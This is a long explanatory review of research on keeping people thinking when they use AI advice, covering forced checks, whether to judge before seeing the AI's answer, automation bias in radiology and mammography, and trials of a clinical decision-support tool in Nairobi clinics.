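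A human check that doesn't work can do harm if it makes a bad system look safe. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it, though the chief himself said it was wrong 96% of the time. An officer who caught 40% of its wrong matches would still miss most of them. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose to use the system.

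Green finds a related problem in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that changes none is useless.

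Opponents of forced checks can use Green's evidence, but he doesn't want governments to remove the human and let the algorithm decide. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval for the plan before they adopt a system. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he wants people to decide alone. He would leave most of the work to the algorithm only when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement in those cases could make decisions worse. Green lists cognitive forcing among the more promising ways to improve oversight, so he would presumably accept a forced check that had passed a test.

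### Saving friction for risky cases

Defenders of friction can accept much of this and still reserve checks for the cases that need them, as Buçinca and colleagues propose. Suppose the loan model is right 90% of the time, and the bank can identify the fifth of files on which it is right only 60% of the time. In the earlier example, checking every file lowered the officer's accuracy from 87.5% to 86.8%. Checking only the risky fifth would raise it to 88.7% and take her eight minutes a day instead of 40. If the bank picked the fifth at random, she would be slightly less accurate than with no checks.

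Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, examine two ways of picking out files by the model's own uncertainty. Selective abstention hides an uncertain prediction, so the officer decides alone. Selective friction shows it to her with a yellow flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is

**H = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)**

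where *q* is the model's estimate of the chance that the applicant will default. H is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *q* is 50%. A threshold of 0.81 would flag applicants whose estimated chance of default is between about 25% and 75%.

The flag is useful only if those estimates are sound, meaning that about 30% of applicants with an estimate of 30% default. Sargeant and colleagues note that developers rarely check this for the whole population, let alone for each demographic group. Applicants from groups that lenders have historically turned away often have thin credit records, so the model's predictions for them are less certain and it would flag them more often. Under selective abstention, these applicants could wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The researchers conclude that both designs risk unlawful discrimination in the UK. They prefer the flag because the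 officer still sees the prediction, but they are unsure whether the flag improves decisions.

A tool could also look for signs that a user needs to slow down, such as vague questions. *Disrupting Cognitive Passivity* (2026) raises this possibility but warns that beginners often don't realize when they would benefit from thinking harder. It leaves open whether a tool should risk frustrating them by slowing them down when it can't determine whether they need it.

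The bank knows the size of each loan in advance, so it doesn't have to rely on the model's uncertainty or the officer's behaviour. It could, for example, require a check on every approval above £50,000, which would also cover the large loans that the model is confidently wrong about.

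## Whether to commit to a judgment before seeing the AI's

A bank that makes its loan officer check large loans still has to decide when to show her the AI's recommendation. She can record her own judgment before she sees the AI's (human-first order) or see the AI's first (AI-first order). Buçinca and colleagues included human-first order among the forcing designs they tested in 2021, but their experiment couldn't show whether it worked better than a delay or a button.

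The case for human-first order rests on anchoring, the tendency of the first judgment people see to influence the ones they make afterwards. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can pull people's estimates towards it. If the officer sees "decline" before she opens the bakery's file, she may read the fall in takings as a sign of failure. If she has already written "approve, seasonal dip", she has an independent opinion, and a disagreement with the model gives her a reason to look again.

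The argument against committing first is that people tend to defend an answer once they have given it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research which found that people struggle to reverse decisions and regret reversals more, even when these improve the outcome. Reopening a finished file also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. The officer may therefore dismiss a recommendation that she would have found useful before she decided.

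Both predictions could be right, in which case the better order depends on whether people lose more by following bad advice they saw before making their own judgment or by ignoring good advice they saw afterward.

### How far advice moves people

A common measure of influence is the weight of advice:

**Weight of advice** = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 40% and 1 if she had adopted 60%. A final answer of 30% would have given −0.5, because she would have moved away from the advice.

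A high weight on the AI's answer can be appropriate. Suppose the pathologist's errors and the AI's are independent. If the two are equally accurate, the average of their answers is the best estimate, so the ideal weight is 0.5. If her typical error is 20 points and the AI's is 10, the ideal weight is 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) = 0.8. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, a weight of about 0.3.

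Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology specialists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and then do so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. For half of the images each time, a ten-second countdown put them under pressure. The researchers used a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1:

**Reliance** = distance from initial to final answer ÷ (distance from initial to final answer + distance from final answer to advice)

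Average reliance was 0.51, and it was higher under time pressure (0.54) than without it (0.48). But this version of the measure doesn't account for the direction in which people move. If the pathologist ignores the AI's 60% and happens to say 35% the second time, her reliance is 5 ÷ (5 + 25) = 0.17, as though the AI had influenced her. Few people give exactly the same estimates two weeks apart, and nobody in the study made both sets of estimates without AI, so 0.51 is probably too high. A separate analysis that accounts for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the person's earlier estimate a weight of 0.55.

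The AI reduced the average error from about 14 points to 12. It did less well on whether a sample contains the 25% of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires, a question that matters for treatment. On that question, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong answer to its right one only 29 times.

Everyone in this study worked alone before seeing the AI's judgment, so the study doesn't compare that order with seeing the AI's judgment first. That comparison is difficult because when people see the AI's judgment first, there is no record of what they would have answered alone.

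*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people side with the AI when they disagree with it from whether they do so in the right cases. Suppose the loan officer and the model disagree on ten files, and the model is right about seven of them. If she sides with it on exactly those seven, she gets all ten right. If she sides with it on five of those seven and on two of the three where it is wrong, she still sides with it seven times but gets only six right. Following it every time would have given her seven. Changing whether she judges a file before or after seeing the model's answer could easily affect how often she sides with the model without making her any better at choosing when.

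### Radiologists and dogs

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an early experiment in which some online workers made a prediction before seeing a risk assessment. According to Fogliato and colleagues, asking for a prediction first made people's predictions only marginally more accurate. In a similar experiment published in 2021, Fogliato found neither anchoring nor a difference in accuracy.

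In his later study, nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded which of 33 findings each showed. Eleven saw the AI's predictions along with the image. The other eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the predictions and could then revise them. The researchers treated the majority view of at least ten other radiologists as the correct answer for each finding.

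| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Images on which the radiologist called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

(*Only for findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.)

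The best evidence of anchoring comes from the way the AI flagged findings. It put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. Findings rated 58% and 62% should look much the same on the X-ray, but only the second gets a triangle. In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of findings just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. In the human-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The triangle seems to have had more influence on radiologists who saw it from the start.

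The radiologists in the human-first group were also reluctant to change their minds. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. They had some reason to be reluctant, since only 52% of the findings the AI flagged were present. The AI was right 94% of the time overall, but most dogs have few of the 33 findings, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms.

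On the whole, the order changed how much the radiologists agreed with the AI but not how well they judged when to agree. The AI-first group did a little better when the AI was right and a little worse when it was wrong. The groups, of 11 and eight, were too small for any of the differences in accuracy to be reliable.

One result suggests that people keep thinking after they see the AI's answer first. When AI-first radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 22% of the time, compared with 9% in the human-first group. They seem to have treated the disagreement as a warning. Surprisingly, the human-first order took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image.

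### A randomized trial with physicians

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 paper by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with theirs and criticize each diagnosis. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then gave their answers to the AI and could revise them.

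| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Human-first | 82% |
| AI-first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% is the human-first group's score on their own initial answers, so some of their improvement could have come from a second look at the case. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points, and its results are compatible with anything from a two-point advantage for the human-first order to an eight-point advantage for the AI-first order.

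The AI's own score is 90% in the abstract but 87% in the results section. The 90% is probably a rounded median, since the discussion reports a median of 89.5%. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87% is probably the fairer comparison, and it puts the AI-first physicians two points behind the AI instead of five. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, so neither gap is statistically significant.

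On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026), or about a third of a mark out of four. This is also one of several secondary results, any of which could have been significant by chance.

These physicians were far more willing to revise than the radiologists. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 human-first cases and fell in 12. The AI in this trial gave reasons and criticized each diagnosis, while the radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, which may be easier to dismiss. If so, committing to an answer doesn't by itself make people defend it.

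### When the AI sees the doctor's answer

The human-first physicians pasted their own answers into the chat together with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the researcher who ran the sessions noticed that it didn't seem to.

Everett and colleagues therefore sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's lists with lists that human-first physicians had written for the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 cases (48%) when the AI had seen her list, and in one case (3%) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, and the sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

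This is anchoring in the opposite direction, and it makes a second opinion less informative. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses. The doctor is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%, so when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. Now suppose the AI repeats the doctor's answer in half the cases. They agree more often, but when they do, they are right only 78% of the time. A doctor who doesn't know the AI is doing this will be too confident when it agrees.

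It also makes the comparison between the two orders less fair. The human-first physicians got advice from an AI that had already been given their answers, so their lower score on final diagnosis and next steps might be partly due to worse advice. This problem only affects chatbots and other tools that take the user's opinion as input. The radiologists' AI was never given their answers, and a loan model that uses only the applicant's file wouldn't be given the loan officer's.

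### Essays and other open-ended work

Someone writing an essay has no single answer to commit to before seeing the AI's, so the closest equivalent is to work alone for a while before using a chatbot. In a study of creative writing, Qin and colleagues found that people had more original ideas when they could use a language model only in the second half of the task than when they could use it throughout.

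Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether this depends on how much time people have. They gave 393 people documents that varied in relevance and trustworthiness, and asked them to write an essay justifying a decision about a civic issue. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

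With ten minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than people who started alone. With 30 minutes, those who started alone wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. The extra time greatly improved the work of people who started alone but made little difference to the others.

People with early access and people with late access had the chatbot for the same length of time, so the difference between them comes from the order. When participants had ten minutes in total, though, the late-access group got the chatbot for only the last three minutes and 20 seconds, which may have been too short to use its answers. With 30 minutes, people who never had the chatbot also outperformed those who had it from the start. This suggests that the benefit of late access came mainly from working alone first rather than from the AI's help at the end. Participants'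 ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people probably can't tell from experience which order suits them.

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Google DeepMind, tested a chatbot that unlocked help based on what the user had written rather than after a fixed delay. With "Engage-to-Unlock", people could at first use only a coaching assistant. An assistant that would write text for them became available once a second language model found that their draft stated a position and at least one argument for it.

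The 398 participants wrote about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. To separate the effect of engagement from that of delay, a further group had the same two assistants as the Engage-to-Unlock group, but their writing assistant unlocked on a timer. Each person in this group waited as long as a particular Engage-to-Unlock user had, whatever they had written. When the timer ran out, 16 of them still had a blank page.

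Without AI help, everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support.

| | Ordinary chatbot | Timed unlock | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Messages to the AI | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | 47% | 25% | 27% |
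| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Flawed passages spotted and correctly classified | 38% | 45% | 44% |

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, Engage-to-Unlock led people to write more of the essay themselves and then judge the passages faster, with no significant change in accuracy. Total time was about the same. Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked out their own position understood the sources better and so needed less time to check claims about them.

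The timed group copied about as little text and spent about as long writing as the Engage-to-Unlock group, so these benefits don't seem to depend on unlocking the assistant in response to engagement. Unlocking it that way may explain why Engage-to-Unlock users sent more messages and judged the passages about three minutes faster than the timed group. But the researchers recruited the timed group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Also, 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting the writing assistant, 14 of them because of a software fault.

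Having to wait for the writing assistant may not be the main reason people wrote more themselves with Engage-to-Unlock than with the ordinary chatbot. Fewer than half of the people who unlocked the assistant went on to use it, and 81% of the group's messages went to the coach, which the ordinary chatbot didn't offer. Testing a group with both the coach and the writing assistant available from the start would show whether the wait or the coach made the difference.

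### Choosing an order

Which order is better depends on how accurate the AI is. In the radiology study, accuracy with AI-first order was two points higher when the AI was right and four points lower when it was wrong. On those figures, AI-first order gives more accurate results overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, though this threshold is rough because both differences could be noise. If a loan model were right on about 90% of all files but only 60% of those from seasonal businesses, the threshold would favour showing the officer its recommendation first on most files but asking for her judgment first on seasonal businesses such as the bakery.

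She also needs enough time to form a considered judgment. An officer with 40 files a day has about 12 minutes for each. If the bank makes her record a view before she has read the file properly, it will get a hurried guess that she may feel obliged to defend. Time pressure also made the pathologists rely more on the AI. That is sensible if the AI is more accurate than a rushed specialist, but it means a bank can't count on a busy officer to resist a recommendation she has already seen.

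Anchoring should harm experts' judgments more, because their first judgment is more likely to contain something that the AI missed. But experts also seem to anchor less. Pathologists with more years of experience relied less on the AI, and the radiologists reported critical findings that the AI had flagged at nearly the same rate in both orders (67% and 65%), compared with a gap of 11 points for less serious findings. None of these experiments shows whether order matters more for novices than for experts. Novices may have a different reason to go first. In a study of mathematics practice that Zhi and colleagues cite, students learned more from a language model's explanation if they had already tried the problem.

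Whether the AI sees the person's answer is the easiest of these conditions to control. Telling the model to ignore the answer didn't work in the physicians' trial. But software could send the model only the case, store its analysis, and show it only after the doctor has committed to her own. The model could then compare the two in a separate request.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest still showing the AI's prediction first, but asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they reject a confident prediction about a critical finding. This would make them think about their disagreements, but it would also make disagreeing with the AI more work than agreeing. Asking for reasons on a random selection of cases, whether or not the radiologist agrees, would avoid that.

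A bank could also choose the order at random. If it normally shows the recommendation first but asks for the officer's own judgment first on one randomly chosen file in ten, she has four extra judgments to record each day. From those files, the bank could learn how often she changes her mind after seeing the recommendation and, eventually, whether the loans she approved on the model's advice were repaid.

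## Whether the designs work for clinicians

Medicine is probably the hardest test for designs that keep people thinking. Most experiments so far have recruited lay people, who can gain from almost any competent help. A doctor already knows a lot, so the software has to improve on what she would do alone. If she has 12 minutes for each patient, every prompt takes time from the examination. Her mistakes can kill people, and she remains responsible for them even when the software introduced them.

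Legal liability can push a doctor to follow an AI recommendation or to reject it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Fear of being blamed for disagreeing with the software gives a doctor a reason to agree that is unrelated to the patient.

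### Alerts, critiques and second readers

Hospital software has interrupted doctors with alerts for decades. If a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, an alert typically covers the screen until she changes the order or dismisses the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. They were often right to, because many alerts concern risks that the doctor has already considered or that don't matter for the patient. But a doctor who dismisses 50 pointless alerts a day may well dismiss an important one too.

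In the 1980s, Perry Miller of Yale tried having software critique a doctor's plan. Other medical programs of the time recommended a treatment based on the facts of a case. With Miller's program, ATTENDING, an anaesthetist entered her plan and received a few paragraphs about its risks. If she planned to put a breathing tube into a patient with severe asthma, for example, a critiquing system could warn that the tube might set off an attack and suggest a regional anaesthetic. Miller reasoned that the software should start from the doctor's own approach because good doctors often treat the same patient differently. The drawback was that the doctor had to enter her whole plan into a computer to get the critique.

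Radiology departments have long used software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, distinguish two ways of using it. A "second reader" shows its marks only after the radiologist has read the scan, and a "concurrent reader" shows them from the start. Radiologists find more lung nodules with a second reader than alone, but experienced ones regard it as a "time-thief" because they have to sort through its false alarms. Several studies found concurrent reading faster and only slightly less accurate. A busy department therefore has a reason to choose concurrent reading, even though it protects independent judgment less.

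### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), measured what happens when radiologists see a wrong suggestion from the start. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI system, although the researchers had invented it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

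| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

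These figures don't show how much harm AI does in a real clinic. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than with software in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers didn't compare these results with how the radiologists did without AI. The fall from 82% to 46% may therefore reflect the benefit of right suggestions as well as the harm of wrong ones. For example, if the most experienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the scans correctly alone, right suggestions would have added 17 points and wrong ones would have taken away about 20.

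According to RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, Dratsch suggests showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. A trial that Sánchez reviews offers some evidence that training isn't enough. In it, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. Those who received seriously flawed advice in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice throughout. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so training may still have reduced the harm from bad advice.

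AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cancers. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, but the result still raises a concern about any design that interrupts people only when the AI finds something wrong.

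Still, radiologists who are vulnerable to wrong suggestions from AI can do better with it overall if the errors are rare enough. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and selected the riskier scans for a second radiologist to read. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% fewer readings. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group.

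### A chatbot without a workflow

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested the effect of simply giving doctors access to a chatbot. They gave 50 American physicians an hour for up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works and decided for themselves how to use it.

The physicians' median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, as the results are compatible with anything from a four-point loss to an eight-point gain. GPT-4 alone scored 92% with a prompt the researchers had carefully refined, so the physicians had access to better answers than most of them gave. Goh and colleagues suggest teaching doctors to write better prompts or building ready-made prompts into the software they already use.

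Physicians did score higher with AI in the later trial by Everett and colleagues, who gave them a set workflow. But no group had an ordinary chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the workflow caused the improvement.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and usually work without a doctor to consult. Michigan Public (2026) describes how the clinic's AI tool prompted one of them, Njeri, to check an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a congenital defect that she said she would have missed "on any other day."

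The tool, AI Consult, runs inside the software where clinicians write their notes. Whenever Njeri moves on from a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or prescription, the tool sends her notes to GPT-4o, which checks them against Kenyan guidelines. She sees one of three signals, usually within three seconds.

| Signal | Meaning | What she has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | No concerns | Nothing |
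| Yellow bell | Moderate concerns | Open it if she wants to |
| Red pop-up | A serious safety concern | Read and acknowledge it before going on |

Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a common cold. A red pop-up alert might explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses and suggest removing the prescription. She can change it or leave it. The design resembles Miller's, since she commits to a decision before the software criticizes it, but the software reads notes she has to write anyway and forces her to stop only for red alerts.

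*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the several failures that led Penda to this design. In the first version, clinicians had to press a button for advice. They did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried checking the record when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually told the patient what would happen next, and changing the plan was embarrassing. Early red alerts also required details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians don't normally record, so the developers relaxed the threshold. They added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

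From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
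|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it. Based on these figures, avoiding one diagnostic error took about an hour of clinicians' time, in which they also avoided at least one treatment error.

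The panel rated what clinicians wrote, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but only now recorded the answer would appear to have improved. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients didn't answer the follow-up call. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

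When the tool's final signal on treatment was a green tick, physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits. If clinicians relax when they see a tick, as the breast-screening readers seem to have done when the AI marked nothing, the tool could make some of these errors harder to catch.

### Persuading clinicians to use it

During the first month, AI Consult made little difference. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software recorded alerts for all clinicians but displayed them only to those with the tool, and the share began at 35–40% in both groups. Diagnostic and treatment errors didn't fall significantly that month either.

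Penda's managers then chose a respected clinician at each clinic to promote the tool, coached people individually and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. All the reductions in the error table come from this later period.

Coaching probably helped, but Penda had also made the software faster and rewritten its prompts during the first month, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from the effect of those changes. The interface lets a clinician keep her prescription after a red alert, but her manager then counts the visit against her in the ranking. She might avoid that by rewording the note until the alert disappears, without changing the treatment.

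Such pressure is easier to defend if the advice is nearly always right. Penda audited 100 cases from the tool's first version and found no unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 records from 2024, and the physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 7.8% of them. Penda has since redesigned the tool, but these results are a good reason for someone other than its owner to check the advice before managers rank people on following it.

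### The randomized trial

A trial of whether patients benefit followed almost immediately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed urgent or more specialized care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

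Treatment failed slightly more often with AI Consult (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The direction probably changed because the two groups were spread differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% in the other. Neither result is statistically significant (p = 0.13 after adjustment), and the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

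The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. The trial also began only four days after the earlier rollout ended. Some clinicians in the control group may have learned from using AI Consult during that rollout, which would make the tool look less useful than it is.

Physicians again preferred the notes written by clinicians who had the tool. The odds that they considered the diagnosis appropriate were 1.7 times as high for these clinicians, and so were the odds for the treatment plan. But both groups prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever about equally often, and the tool didn't improve the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Care may therefore have improved less than the notes did.

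This time, nobody offered clinicians extra incentives to follow the alerts. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts along with what the clinicians did about them. Leaving out 40 that they rated neutral, the results were:

| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918 alerts) | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
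| Unsafe or inappropriate (42 alerts) | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians were more likely to ignore bad advice than good, but they fully followed bad advice about as often as good. The 42 bad alerts are too few to say much about overreliance. Underreliance was more common because most of the advice was good.

Clinicians ignored 232 alerts, including six whose advice the panel considered unsafe. The panel thought ignoring the alert was justified in only 18 of the 232 cases.

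### Working without the AI

A tool can improve care while it is running and still leave clinicians worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial of 685 patients that tested software that marks possible growths on the live video. The software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

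In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI polyp-detection software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to notice things for them. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and once the software was available, doctors may have used it for the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would lower the rate among the rest. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they couldn't adjust for all of them. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall lasts.

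Even if the loss is real, a hospital would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 30% of colonoscopies. This assumes that the detection rate rises by 14 points when the software is on and falls by six when it is off. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies from different hospitals, and patients whose doctors have to work without the software would still be worse off.

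Trainees may be at greater risk because they have less skill of their own to rely on. Gleeson and colleagues worry that if software replaces the supervisor as second reader, trainees will learn that they missed something but not why. Some may start reading the AI's results first when they are on call alone, and never become good enough to challenge them.

No design in this section has been shown in a proper test to prevent loss of skill. The Polish doctors used software that marked growths during the examination, so their results don't show whether a second reader or a forced pause would have protected their skills. Agweyu and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out which design choices encourage clinicians to reason and which erode their skills. Sánchez proposes that doctors list their own possible diagnoses before consulting an AI and regularly practise without it, but acknowledges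 that nobody has evaluated how this affects their diagnoses.

The most hopeful evidence comes from AI Consult. Among clinicians who had it, the share of visits with a red result on the first check of any part of the record fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 rollout. Among those without it, the share stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. But the clinicians may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o rates well, and they had the tool throughout, so the drop doesn't show how they would perform without it.

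Penda could fairly easily test whether AI Consult is a boost, because its software can record alerts without displaying them. It could hide the alerts from a random half of its experienced users for a month and have physicians independently examine some of their patients. If those clinicians made no more mistakes than colleagues who still saw the alerts, that would be good evidence of a boost. Penda would need to keep displaying the most serious alerts, because few patients would agree to go without them.

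## Whether users accept the extra effort and companies will ask it of them

Penda could redesign AI Consult because it ran the software and employed the people who used it. Even so, its clinicians often ignored the first version, which ran only when they pressed a button. Most people who use AI are freer to close a tool that slows them down and open another. A design that makes people think needs users who will put up with it and a company willing to offer it.

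Users may not choose the designs they say they like, or keep using the ones they choose. A loan officer might complain in a survey about a prompt, choose the version with it because she is afraid of approving a bad loan, and turn it off two months later.

### Why people say they skip the thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had used it for and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%), for example by setting a clear goal or checking the answer against another source. The researchers sorted the participants' explanations of what hindered critical thinking. The last column of the table is an inference from those explanations, not a finding of the survey.

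| What got in the way | People who mentioned it | Would a forced pause help? |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Perhaps, if the trust was misplaced |
| They couldn't improve the AI's answer | 72 | Probably not |
| They couldn't check the answer | 58 | Not without evidence to check it against |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 | Perhaps, but little would depend on it |
| They had no time | 44 | No, it would take up more time |
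| The output was secondary to their goal | 14 | Seldom |
| Checking wasn't part of their job | 11 | No |

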